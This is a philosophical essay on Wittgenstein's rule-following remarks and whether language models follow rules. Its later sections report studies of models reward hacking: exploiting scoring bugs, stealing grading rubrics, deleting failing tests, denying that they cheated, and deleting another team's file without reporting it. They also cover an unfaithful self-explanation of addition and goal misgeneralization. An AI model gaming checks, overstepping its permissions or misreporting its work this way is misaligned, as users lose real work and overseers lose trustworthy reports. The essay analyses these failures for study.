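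Boghossian (2025), reviewing *Wittgenstein and the Possibility of Meaning*, opens with his own four conditions on following a rule. Miller has the most trouble meeting the condition about rationalizing. He can say that Jones has accepted the rule for "+" and that this explains why Jones answers 125. But to make the answer reasonable from Jones's point of view, Miller has to rely on the claim that a trained person sees what the rule requires without a further inference, a claim Reiland found unsatisfying. Sultanescu (2024) offers a different reply to Wright that does not appeal to training, practice or custom.

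Miller presents his view as an answer to Kripke's sceptic, whereas McDowell and Stroud think the sceptic raised no good question. This disagreement affects what philosophers should do next, but it makes little difference to how anyone would judge whether Jones intends to add. They would watch him do some sums, ask him to explain a few, and see what he did when someone pointed out a slip.

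## Whether a machine can meet the ordinary criteria for following a rule

A language model can now take the same examination as Jones. Engineers train this kind of computer program on an enormous amount of human writing to predict how a text continues, then adjust it using people's judgements of its answers. A current model asked to continue "+2" after 1000 writes 1002. It also gives a sensible explanation of why 1004 would be wrong, and it can find the mistake in a child's exercise. If no constitutive fact lies behind Jones's understanding, what justifies saying that he follows the rule but the model only produces numerals that fit it?

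Wittgenstein died in 1951 and never saw such a program, but he often wrote about machines, usually to examine what we say about people.

### Reading-machines and calculating machines

In §156 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein uses "reading" for turning print into speech, or dictation into writing, whether or not the reader understands it. In §157, he imagines that we train human beings "or creatures of some other kind" as reading-machines. An untrained pupil looks at a word and happens to make roughly the right sound. A bystander says that he is reading, but the teacher calls it an accident. The pupil goes on getting words right, and after a while the teacher says that he can read. Wittgenstein thinks it makes no sense to ask whether the pupil was already reading that first word, unless we define the first word a pupil reads as, for example, the first in his first run of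 fifty correct words.

It would make sense to ask which word was the first one read by a machine that turned marks into sounds as a pianola does, because we could say that it began to read when someone connected certain wires. With the living reading-machines, "reading" means reacting to written signs in certain ways, and the teacher can apply the word without a theory about any mechanism. Someone objects in §158 that this is only because we know too little about the brain. Wittgenstein asks how the objector knows that there must be a "reading connexion" to find, and suggests that this is just a form of explanation we find very convincing.

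In §149 Wittgenstein considers the idea that knowing the alphabet is a state of a mental apparatus, perhaps the brain, that explains what a person does. He objects that such a state ought to have two criteria, what the apparatus does and how it is built. We judge whether a child knows the alphabet only by what she says and does. We have both criteria for a pocket calculator, because an engineer can trace its adding circuit without pressing a key.

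A language model is more like the child than one might expect. Engineers can print out every number in it, but for the most part they have to test it to find out whether it will continue "+2" correctly, because they cannot tell from the numbers. If they find a part that is active whenever the model does sums, they call it the adding part because of what the model does. So knowing how a model is built gives us little independent help in deciding which rule, if any, it follows.

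It is a mistake to say, as people sometimes do, that a computer follows rules better than we do because it cannot help following them. Wittgenstein's distinction between the machine as symbol and the actual machine, at §§193 and 194, helps to explain why. We can give someone a drawing of a machine and expect him to derive the movement of its parts, just as we can give him a number by calling it the twenty-fifth in the series 1, 4, 9, 16. If he derives the wrong movement, or a number other than 625, he has made a mistake. A computer program on paper resembles the drawing. If it calls for adding 2 to 1000 and a faulty chip produces 1004, the program still requires 1002. The rule itself allows no exceptions, and the chip's reliability, however great, does not show that the chip is following it.

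In part V of the *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, Wittgenstein asks whether a calculating machine calculates. He imagines one that came into existence by accident and produces the product of 25 and 20 when an animal walks over its keys. He comments that it is essential to mathematics that people also use its signs "in mufti" (in civilian clothes), that is, outside mathematics. Nobody has used the accidental machine's "500" to order chairs for 25 rows of 20. An office calculator's "500" does have such a use, although the clerk orders the chairs. A language model that runs a firm's purchasing can order them itself, so Wittgenstein's remark gives less reason to deny that the model calculates than to deny that either calculator does.

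The best-known of these passages are §§359 and 360. A speaker insists that a machine cannot think, and Wittgenstein asks, "Is that an empirical statement?" He answers that it is not, and that we say only of a human being "and what is like one" that it thinks, though we also say it of dolls and no doubt of spirits. If he is right, no discovery about a machine's circuits will settle whether it can think. But he doesn't say how much like a human being a thing has to be, or in which respects, and the later arguments are largely about this.

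### Hacker's and Shanker's case against the machine

Hacker discussed machines at length in "Men, Minds and Machines", an essay in his *Wittgenstein: Meaning and Mind* (1990). A calculator's makers design it so that its answers accord with the rules of arithmetic, but this does not mean that the calculator follows those rules. If it displayed 5 for 68 + 57, we would have it repaired rather than try to explain the mistake to it. It cannot cite a rule to justify its answer or use one to correct someone else's. Of the ordinary criteria for understanding a rule, it meets only that of getting correct results.

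Stuart Shanker, in *Wittgenstein's Remarks on the Foundations of AI* (1998), traces the opposite view to Alan Turing. In 1936 Turing analysed computation by describing a clerk who works with pencil and paper, attending to a few symbols at a time and following very simple instructions. He then described a machine that does the same work. This can make it seem that the machine also follows the clerk's instructions, only mindlessly. Wittgenstein remarked of Turing's machines, "These machines are humans who calculate."

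Shanker objects that when we say the clerk follows an instruction mechanically, we mean that she follows it without having to think. She could still tell a new colleague what it requires and correct a mistake. The instructions can be simplified until they need almost no thought, but a row of switches still wouldn't be following them or any other rule.

Hacker and Shanker seem right about calculators, although one could object that we don't always insist on explanations. In §236 Wittgenstein mentions calculating prodigies who get the right answer but cannot say how, and asks, "Are we to say that they do not calculate?" He adds only that this is a family of cases. Unlike a calculator, though, a prodigy who cannot explain how she multiplied two large numbers can still count her change, knows what a product is for, and will take back an answer if she has misheard the question.

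Their argument doesn't carry over easily to a language model, whose output includes explanations, justifications and corrections. Hacker has another argument that does apply, which is that thinking is a capacity of living creatures, which have wants and purposes and show them in how they live. On this view, a machine that talked well but wanted nothing would not qualify. This might matter for rules because Blackburn's point about practice was that a rule-follower cares whether he succeeds, as the solitary calendar-keeper does because he has to eat the fish. A model that produces 1004 has no such stake in the result. Still, people follow many rules without caring about the outcome. A bored clerk who would be happy to see the firm collapse can add up its invoices correctly, and we say that he is adding. Hacker could answer that the clerk at least wants his wages and his lunch, and that a creature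 with no wants at all could not be bored or careful either. This is a reason not to apply some words to the model, such as "careful", but it is less clearly a reason not to say that the model is adding.

### The case from public criteria

Wittgenstein's opposition to the idea of hidden mental processes can also be used to argue that a machine can follow rules. Nyiri's *Wittgenstein and the Problem of Machine Consciousness* traces this opposition to Wittgenstein's arguments about meaning as use in 1930 and 1931. On 29 June 1930 Wittgenstein wrote in his notebook that "Thinking is the use of symbols", and some pages later that thought must be "something quite pedestrian". If thinking is the use of symbols, the lack of a hidden process does not by itself stop something that uses symbols well from thinking.

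Applied to rules, the argument goes like this:

1. By the ordinary criteria, someone who applies, explains and corrects applications of "+2" understands it.
2. These criteria are not evidence for a further state hidden behind them.
3. A language model's output includes correct applications, explanations and corrections of "+2".
4. So nobody can deny that the model understands "+2" on the ground that something is missing inside.

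This conclusion about AI is an inference from what McDowell, Baker and Hacker say about people. McDowell did not draw it, nor did Baker and Hacker in their writings on rules, and Hacker resists it in his essay on machines. It rules out only one reason for denying that a machine can follow a rule, and there may be others.

An obvious candidate for the missing thing is the experience of understanding. Wittgenstein considers a similar idea in §160, where a drug makes a fluent reader feel, as he reads an unfamiliar text aloud, that he is reciting something he knows by heart. We would hardly let this sensation decide that he isn't reading. If the wrong feeling does not disqualify him, it is difficult to see why the absence of a feeling should disqualify a model, at least from following "+2". (Whether it could be in pain is another matter.)

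Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues against the model and at one point seems to rely on something missing inside it. People train models partly by choosing the answers they prefer. According to Fenoglio, this does not give a model their reasons for the choice, because "there is nowhere inside the system for reasons to reside". A quietist should be uneasy with that claim, because nobody has found a place inside the teacher where her reasons for writing 1002 reside, and if someone did, we would still judge her reasons by what she said and did. Elsewhere, Fenoglio denies that a richer inner representation of the world would bring a machine any closer to meaning, which fits the quietist view much better.

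A more promising way to resist the conclusion is to question the third step by asking whether the model's output contains explanations and corrections. The same behavior can count as one activity in one setting and as a different activity in another. In §200 Wittgenstein imagines two members of a tribe that has no games, who sit at a chessboard and go through the moves of a game. We would say they were playing chess. He then supposes that they instead yell and stamp in a way that could be translated, move by move, into a game of chess. He asks whether we would still say that they were playing, and adds, "What right would one have to say so?"

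Wittgenstein's gramophone in §344 shows the same difficulty. It can play a recording of a teacher explaining why 1004 is wrong, but it explains nothing, since it would play the same words whatever the pupil had written. A language model, by contrast, produces different comments for a pupil who wrote 1003 and one who wrote 1004, and if the pupil replies that he thought the step doubled after 1000, it produces an answer to that. We don't need a clever translation to see these as comments on arithmetic, because they are in English and pupils learn from them.

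Most philosophers who have recently applied Wittgenstein to language models do not credit the models with understanding. Fenoglio summarises several of these philosophers' views. Fintan Mallory argued in 2023 that Wittgenstein's rejection of inner meanings helps to explain how a model can produce coherent language without understanding as humans do. W. J. T. Mollema held in 2024 that models are language users in a functional sense, but that Wittgenstein does not support describing them in psychological terms. Marie Theresa O'Connor concluded in 2025 that behaviour alone cannot settle whether models take part in our language-games. If she is right, something other than behaviour must matter, and for a quietist this can only be the surroundings in which the behaviour occurs.

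### Regularity, correction and membership

The dispute about the solitary calendar-keeper produced three requirements for following a rule. The rule-follower must act regularly enough for someone else to learn the rule from his conduct, and it must be possible to use the rule to correct what he does. According to Malcolm and McDowell, he must also belong to a community.

In §237, Wittgenstein illustrates the demand for regularity with a man who draws one compass point along a line while the other point traces a second line. He keeps changing the opening of the compasses, apparently with great precision, and watches the first line closely as if it determined what he should do. We find no pattern in the changes and cannot learn to do what he does, so we would not say that the line was his rule. A model that continues "+2" correctly for as long as anyone watches does show the regularity that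 this man lacks.

Emanuele Bottazzi Grifoni and Roberta Ferrario argued in 2025 that models lack a subtler kind of regularity. On Fenoglio's account, they think a model cannot keep its reference points fixed through a conversation that includes denials and contradictions, so communication with it is an illusion. Suppose a model writes 1002, the user insists on 1004, and the model thanks him for the correction. We would doubt that a pupil who gave way like this had grasped the rule. But pupils do give way to confident adults, some sooner than others. The objection therefore gives us a reason to test particular models under pressure, but it does not show that models as such fail to meet the demand.

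A model is corrected both during training and in conversation. In training, people judge its answers and a program adjusts its parameters accordingly. This resembles the teaching in §208, where the teacher influences a pupil by "expressions of agreement, rejection, expectation, encouragement". It also resembles the conditioning that McDowell contrasted with going by a signpost, since a process that merely makes some outputs more frequent need not teach a rule. But children's early training is partly like that too. The important question is whether the learner can later be corrected *by the rule*. If a user writes "You skipped a number", a model will usually go back to the right line, supply the missing numeral and leave the rest alone. It needs no further training to do this, whereas a calculator could not use the remark at all.

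Wittgenstein says in §162 that a pupil who copies print into handwriting shows that he is deriving the handwriting from the print by consulting a table of letters. A model that writes out a rule before applying it seems to consult the rule in the same way. But the written rule may sometimes have no influence on the model's answer, just as a person can recite a rule and then guess. Researchers can test for this influence by experiment.

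Fenoglio's main argument concerns membership. Fenoglio calls conversation between people and a language model "asymmetric communication" because only the people judge whether the model's output is correct, only they are answerable for the consequences, and the output counts for something only when they take it up. The paper relies on the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom speaking a language means keeping track of what each speaker is committed to and entitled to say. Someone who asserts that 1002 comes next can be challenged, and loses credibility if she cannot defend it. Fenoglio holds that a model does not hold this kind of position among speakers, however capable it is, and that no behaviour could show otherwise, because having a position is not a matter of behaviour. The paper leaves open whether future institutions could give machines such a position.

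This is partly right. Wittgenstein writes in §268 that my right hand can put money into my left hand, and even write a deed of gift, but the practical consequences would not be those of a gift. Similarly, a model can produce the sentence "I promise to deliver the figures by Friday", but if the figures are late, the customer's complaint is against the firm that uses the model.

Following "+2" is not much like making a promise, though. A six-year-old cannot sign a contract, and her parents pay for damage she causes, yet she can continue a series of even numbers and know when she has gone wrong. Fenoglio could reply that people hold her to account in small ways, by praising her and expecting her to do better next time. But people also point out a model's mistakes to it, and stop relying on it if it makes too many. The clearest difference is that the child minds making mistakes. This brings back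 Hacker's argument about wants, and it does not depend on her position among other speakers.

Fenoglio also appeals to Kripke for the claim that no fact about an isolated system determines how it ought to continue. McDowell, Baker and Hacker reject the reading of Wittgenstein that this claim comes from. Even someone who accepts the claim must apply it to people too, so it cannot alone distinguish the model from the child. The model is also hardly isolated, since millions of people wrote its training text and others corrected its answers.

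Whether a model meets the demand for membership therefore depends on how strong the demand is. Baker and Hacker required only that others could learn the rule and judge its applications. They did not apply this requirement to machines, but a model would meet it, since people can plainly learn and judge its "+2". Malcolm required people who act in agreement with one another. A model's answers agree with ours, but he might have denied that producing them is a way of acting in our practice. McDowell would ask whether the model has learnt to hear what people mean. He has in mind a custom that people enter by living in it, whereas a model learns from what people wrote, including a great deal about signposts it has never had to follow. That could count against it on his view, but this too is an inference, and he doesn't say in his 1984 paper how much of a custom someone has to have lived through.

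The weaker requirement, that a rule need only be one others could learn, was better supported in the case of the calendar-keeper, and nothing about machines makes the stronger ones more plausible. Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues reported in 2025 that conventions emerge among language models that interact with one another. Fenoglio says these conventions are only stable patterns until people take them up. But under the weaker requirement they could already be rules, provided the models treat departures from them as mistakes.

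### What a few correct steps show

A better reason for caution is that we can conclude only so much from a given performance. This reason applies even if the model lacks nothing internally and has a place in our community.

A teacher who sees a child write the even numbers correctly up to 60 will usually say that he has got it. Wittgenstein could set no limit at which she may say this, but in practice a short stretch is enough, because children who get that far nearly always go on as we do. Nobody has met a pupil like the one in §185, who writes the series correctly up to 1000 and then continues with 1004 and 1008. If half of every class behaved like him, a teacher who saw a correct series up to 1000 could predict very little about what came next.

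Wittgenstein notes that our concepts depend on facts so general that we seldom mention them. In §142 he says that we could no longer price cheese by weighing it if lumps of cheese frequently grew or shrank for no obvious reason. The scales would still work, but there would be no point in using them. In §206 he imagines an explorer among people whose language he doesn't know, and says that "the common behaviour of mankind is the system of reference" by which we interpret an unknown language. The explorer can work out which sounds are orders because he knows roughly how people behave when they give and obey them.

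Suppose a learner that doesn't share our natural reactions passes the same tests as the child. It might have taken "+2" in some other way that matches ours for every number in the tests. The teacher has a reason to hesitate that she doesn't have with the child, so the same correct steps give her less justification for saying that the learner has grasped the rule she meant. McDowell, Baker and Hacker did not apply their views to AI in this way, but the argument fits Baker and Hacker's principle that a doubt needs a reason. Kripke's sceptic offers no reason for suspecting Jones in particular. But if a learner acquired its abilities in an entirely different way from any human, that is an ordinary reason for doubt, and someone who has no sympathy with the sceptic can accept it.

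The natural reply is that a language model, unlike an arbitrary alien, learnt from human writing, which is full of evidence of how people react. In that writing, people counting in twos put 1002 after 1000, and someone asked for a broom brings the whole broom. A model trained to predict such texts will tend to continue them as we would, whether or not anything like our reactions produces the continuation. The §185 pupil is therefore a poor comparison for a model doing elementary arithmetic, which anyone can check and on which there is a vast amount of text. The reply is weaker where there is little text to learn from. People seldom write down what they would never think of doing, and they had written little about what a program should do with full access to a company's computers, because until recently no program had such access.

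Another reply is to test more. Engineers can give a model ten thousand exercises overnight, far more than a teacher can give a child. This helps a good deal, and it would be unreasonable to demand that the tests cover every case, since tests of a child don't either. But we trust a child in untested cases because we have long experience with human beings. Experience with models can build similar trust, though each new model is trained somewhat differently, so experience with the last one may not carry over.

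Fenoglio draws a much stronger conclusion from a similar thought, using Wittgenstein's remark that we could not understand a lion if it could talk. A listener might match the lion's words to what it does, but this would be projection, since we do not share the life in which the words have their significance. Fenoglio says that this applies even more strongly to language models. Yet we do understand a model's "1002 comes next, because you are adding two", and can use it to correct an exercise. But we lack the assurance, which we would have with a child, that whatever produced this sentence will also produce the right step in circumstances unlike any we have tried. More evidence can supply some of that assurance, whereas on Fenoglio's view no amount of evidence would make any difference.

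If the manager gives her order, "Make the failing tests pass", to a model instead of a programmer, the model's record might not show which rule it is following. Suppose it repairs the product on ninety-nine occasions. With a human colleague, she would not wonder about the hundredth. But on the hundredth the fault is very hard to find, and the model deletes the test. It may have been following the rule she intended and lapsed, as a tired programmer might. Or it may have been following a rule such as "get a clean report by the easiest means" all along, which required repairs as long as repairs were easy. The first ninety-nine occasions fit both explanations. To tell which is right, she would have to look at what the model does when repairs are difficult and nobody seems to be checking, and at whether it reports the deletion or hides it.

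## What language models show about knowing an intended rule, 2025 and 2026

The manager can't tell from ninety-nine good repairs which rule her model was following, so she may want someone to look inside it. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have done this for addition. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024, gets from 36 + 59 to 95.

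### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The inside of a model is hard to read because most of its artificial neurons take part in many unrelated jobs. The researchers therefore trained a more readable substitute for part of the model, made up of 30 million "features". Many features become active only on a narrow range of text, and the researchers labelled each one from the texts that activated it. They then drew a graph of which features affected which others on the way to an answer. To test such graphs, they weakened or swapped features in the original model and checked whether its answers changed as predicted.

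The graph for 36 + 59 has two parallel routes. On the rough route, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates a feature for a sum near 92. On the exact route, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for a sum that ends in 5. The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. When the researchers traced this exchange, they found the same features behind the 95 as before, so the reply was a false account of what had gone on inside the model.

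The two routes are at least the right kind of fact to offer Kripke's sceptic, because an engineer could in principle describe them as numbers and connections without mentioning meaning or rules. But the sceptic can raise the same objections he raised against dispositions. The researchers worked out what a feature does by plotting its activity on 10,000 sums, one for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. The plots would look the same if the feature helped compute a quus-like function that matches addition until one of the numbers being added reaches 100. And as with a calculator, the wiring alone would not show that a wrong answer was a malfunction.

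The feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in texts that contain no sums. In one, the model had to predict the publication year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volumes count from 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The same component therefore helps the model answer a sum in one text and date an article in another. We can't tell which of these the model is doing from a description of the component alone, so we have to look at the text it is working on.

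Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The sceptic could ask the same questions even about a complete graph.

A quietist never looked for the fact the sceptic demands, so this failure shouldn't trouble her. The model's false reply might trouble her, because explaining a rule is one of the ordinary criteria for understanding it. But "How did you get that?" can be a request for an account of how someone reached the answer or for a justification of it. Someone who asks it about a sum often wants to know why the answer is right, and a description of the school method explains why. Many adults would give the same reply about a sum whose answer simply came to them. On Baker and Hacker's view, to explain a rule is to state a standard for correct answers, which one can do without knowing anything about the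 mechanism that produces them.

The quietist still has a reason to care. The researchers suggest that the model learnt to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learnt to add by a different process. A child who explains carrying usually gets her answers by carrying, so her explanation is a good reason to expect her to manage longer sums. The same explanation from the model is a weaker reason, because the model may get its answers by another method that fails on longer sums.

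### The Kripkean test

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), three researchers in Toulouse, tried to measure how often a model's answers come from the rule it is given. Their paper, *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, begins with plus and quus. They argue that a model's success on new examples shows only that it can handle another finite set of uses. They propose testing whether a model can form a general rule and keep applying it as the cases grow, and they ran such tests on ten open-weight models.

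One experiment tested language models on 214 pairs of school word problems. In one example, Janet has 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each. The model has to write the formula (*a* − *b* − *c*)*d*, then apply its own formula to a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and 53, and sells the rest at $17 each. When two sizes of the model Qwen3 could solve the second problem any way they liked, the larger scored 91.6% and the smaller 90.2%. When they had to use their own formulas, the larger scored 86.9% and the smaller 72.0%.

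The researchers then increased the quantities in the second problem. The larger Qwen3 had written the correct formula for 191 problems. It calculated 181 of these correctly with the original quantities, but only 90 at the largest scale.

In another experiment the researchers supplied the rule themselves, a version of column addition. The model had to add the last digit of each number and the carry, write down the result, remove those digits and repeat, showing every stage before giving the sum. With five-digit numbers, the larger Qwen3 got 90 of 100 sums right, but it carried out the stages correctly in only 24 of those 90. With 35-digit numbers, it got 39 sums right. Between the same two lengths, Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta, fell from 82 correct sums to none.

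In most of the 90 cases, the written stages contained an error that did not appear in the sum, which suggests that the model did not get the sum from those stages.

Barman and colleagues think that a model which had learnt addition should lose accuracy gradually as numbers get longer, while one that had learnt patterns tied to the lengths in its training should collapse. A human clerk's accuracy would also fall with length, because each digit is another chance to slip. If a clerk got 90% of five-digit sums right and was equally likely to slip at every digit, she would get 0.9⁷, or about 48%, of 35-digit sums right. The larger Qwen3 got 39%, which isn't much worse. A clerk who started at 82% would end at about 25%, whereas Llama ended at zero. Accumulated slips might therefore explain most of Qwen3's decline but not Llama's. Still, Qwen3 can hardly have been working like the clerk if most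 of its correct sums did not come from the stages it wrote.

The experiments cannot answer Kripke. A model that added 35-digit numbers perfectly would still fit a function that departs from addition at 36 digits, so Barman and colleagues' argument against ordinary benchmarks also applies to their own. Their results give a more ordinary reason for doubt, because some models stop giving correct answers soon after the cases become unfamiliar. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025 and are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to what the newer models can do, but the distinction between a correct answer and a correct use of the rule holds for any model.

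### Being right nearly every time

Much stronger models still make mistakes that a child would not. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 easy questions in families of four, with each family made up of a question and three close variants. One question shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The researchers built a family around a question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, so models fail more often on this exam than they would on easy questions in general.

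The five best of the 18 models tested answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then counted a family of questions as correct only if a model was right consistently, across repeated tries and across the variants. On this measure the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Some of the drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with mistakes that fall at random, will answer four questions in a row correctly only about 89% of the time.

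With several tries allowed, the five best models reached 100% when scored by family, so they had the ability and sometimes failed to use it. Their mistakes therefore don't show that they don't know what the questions mean. Similarly, a woman who miscounts the mugs once in thirty attempts still takes "how many" in the usual sense, since no other rule fits her mistakes better.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. A model that mistakes a yellow letter for a green one is wrong about the sign but may have understood the question perfectly, like Wright's chess player who forgets that she has moved her rook.

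This excuse must have a limit, since a pupil who wrote 1002 after 1000 only one time in three would not have mastered "+2". Wittgenstein declined to say where the limit lies, and it seems to depend on why we are asking. A teacher would say that a pupil who was right 97% of the time understood the rule. At that rate, a company that sent a model the same order ten thousand times a day would have 300 failures a day to deal with. The company could accept, by the teacher's standard, that the model knew what the order meant and still decide not to rely on the model.

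### The coin at the end of the level

A learner that has picked up the wrong rule makes mistakes that follow a pattern. The best-known example among machines predates the models discussed so far. In work presented in 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs from left to right past pits and monsters and earns a reward for touching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the program usually ran on to the end and ignored the coin, while still dodging the monsters skilfully.

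"Get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" had both fitted every training level, just as "+2" and the pupil's rule both fitted every exercise up to 1000. Here the deviant continuation actually happened, rather than being invented by a philosopher. The researchers wanted the program to get the coin, and the game rewarded it for doing so, so nobody needed a constitutive fact to say which rule they had intended. Nor did they need one to discover which pattern the program had picked up, because they only had to move the coin. The failure became much rarer when they placed the coin at random in even a small share of the training levels.

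The program is less like Wittgenstein's pupil than it may seem, because it had received no order and could not explain or correct anything. It is therefore better to say that its behaviour fitted a rule than that it had misunderstood one.

Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind described a similar failure in a language model, also in 2022. They showed the model worked examples in which a computer evaluates expressions such as *x* + *y* after asking the user for the values of the letters. Every example contained two unknowns. When given 6 + 2, the model asked the user what 6 was. The intended rule was to ask for any missing values, but the examples fitted the rule "always ask something first" just as well.

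Someone who tells a current model in plain words to fetch a coin is unlikely to have this problem. But developers also train models by rewarding them for passing automatic checks, and a model may learn to aim at passing the check rather than doing the task. While the checks work, both aims lead to the same behaviour. When a model can pass a check without doing the task, its behaviour can resemble the CoinRun program's, though unlike that program, a language model can often say what the person giving the order wanted.

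### Going against a rule one knows

METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that some models from several developers got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or interfering with the set-up of the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. According to METR, the models showed awareness that they were acting against the user's intentions and disavowed the cheating when asked, so the cause was not a failure to understand what users wanted.

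A model that behaves contrary to an order may still have grasped it, even if understanding a rule is a matter of what one does. According to §201, a person's grasp of a rule shows both in what we call obeying it and in what we call going against it. A driver who slows down for a speed camera and accelerates once he is past it knows the speed limit, and the way he breaks it is part of our evidence that he does.

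The pupil who writes 1004 also goes against the rule, and he doesn't know it. §201 covers both his step and the driver's. It leaves room for someone who knows the rule and breaks it, but doesn't distinguish him from someone who breaks it without knowing it.

Baker and Hacker compare understanding to an ability, which helps explain how such a violator is possible. A woman who can swim does not lose that ability when she stays on the beach. Similarly, someone who can apply an instruction, explain it and correct other people by it may on some occasion do something else. He knows the intended rule but is not following it, because following a rule means acting on it.

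Knowingly breaking a rule cannot be the normal case everywhere. Wittgenstein remarks in §345 that orders are sometimes not obeyed, but that if nobody ever obeyed any, the concept of an order would have lost its purpose. Likewise, a model can knowingly break a rule because many people and models follow it.

One could object that the disavowals METR reports are no better evidence than Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1. Perhaps a model learns to condemn cheating from what people write about it, and learns to cheat by a separate process that the condemnation doesn't affect. That may well be true in some cases. But if the model correctly says which acts the user would reject, and can do so for new examples, it meets the standard we use to judge whether anybody knows what a user wants. The objection casts doubt on whether the model used that knowledge when it cheated, and so on whether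 we should call the cheating deliberate. Hacker would add that a creature without wants cannot do anything deliberately. We can avoid that dispute by asking whether the model's behavior varies with what it would gain and with what others would notice.

Models do not always disavow what they have done. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on tasks that required breaking into simulated computer systems to find a hidden string of characters. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the tasks had clear rules and that all five models tried to get round them, in some cases by explicitly prohibited means. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was 14.1%. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, adds that most of the models would not admit to cheating when asked.

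A model's denial that it cheated is harder to interpret than an admission. The model may know that it cheated and that the questioner would object, but it may also sincerely regard its shortcut as allowed or have lost track of what it did. To check whether it knows the rule, one could show it a record of another model taking the same shortcut and ask whether that was within the rules. If it says that the other model cheated, ignorance of the rule is no longer a good explanation of its denial.

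The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives an idea of how much models differ. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The models worked as agents, carrying out tasks on a computer by themselves. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had the highest rate, 62.8%. The margins of error are wide. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%.

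These rates measure the models' conduct and don't rank how well they know what people mean. In one run that Faisal describes, someone asked an agent to free up space in file storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. It may have thought the request covered any large file, failed to check who was using this one, or known it should leave the file alone. Gray Swan's measure counts the run as cheating in all three cases.

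Still, differences in understanding are unlikely to explain most of the spread. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eighty times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, but it probably does not misread ordinary instructions eighty times as often. The models probably differ much more in how often they follow orders they understand than in how often they understand them. This is an inference, since the scenarios do not test understanding and compliance separately.

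### Misunderstanding, unreliability and knowing violation

Suppose the manager finds that her model has deleted a failing test. It may have misunderstood her and taken deletion as a way to do what she asked. It may have understood her but made a mistake, such as confusing this test with one for a withdrawn feature. Or it may have known that she would object and deleted the test anyway. The deletion looks the same in each case, so she has to consider the model's other output and actions.

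If a model breaks an intended rule only because it misunderstood, a clear prohibition should stop it. Kouremetis (2026) tested this in *Every Model Cheats* with 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, examining each of 1,518 runs. With no instruction about cheating, the models cheated at a rate of 33.0%. Under the strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate was 8.5%. The drop doesn't show whether the models had misunderstood, because a prohibition can inform a model that didn't know the rule or deter one that did. But the remaining 8.5% cannot be due to a lack of information about what the testers wanted.

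Sometimes it is unclear what the person giving an instruction wanted. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a study of 731 runs in which Claude Opus 4.8 tried to repair software faults. An automated auditor judged that in 63% of the successful repairs, the model had retrieved a known solution rather than working one out. People who set tests object to this, but a programmer asked by a manager to repair a fault would be foolish not to use a published repair, and the manager would probably be grateful. A model that hasn't been told it is taking a test has some excuse for doing the same.

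The same review reports a less excusable case from METR, which found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one set of tasks. It used elaborate methods to steal the grading rubric from the testing software. A model can't easily do that by accident, and it must have some idea of what a rubric is for to go after one.

Teammates' behaviour can also change what a model has reason to think an order allows. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, which were based on six leading models and could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Some agents learnt at the start that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% of these cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94%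 cheated.

That second figure is weak evidence that the agents knowingly broke a rule, though it is alarming for anyone who runs a team of them. An order belongs to a custom, and an agent that sees its team's reviewer accept a shortcut has some reason to conclude that shortcuts are customary there. The programmer whose manager had deleted tests herself would have the same reason. The 34% of agents that cheated after an AI reviewer had *rejected* the cheat are stronger evidence, because they had reason to think the shortcut was not acceptable.

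Repeating a task helps to identify unreliability. If a model fails now and then for no apparent reason, and its failures are as likely to hurt its score as to help it, it resembles the models that miscount mugs. If it fails in the same way whenever two features of the task that usually occur together are separated, as the CoinRun program did when the coin moved, it has probably learnt something other than what its instructor meant. If it departs from the order mainly when the honest work is hard and the shortcut would raise its score, the manager should suspect that it knows what the order meant. The suspicion becomes stronger if the model follows the order whenever it can see signs that somebody is checking.

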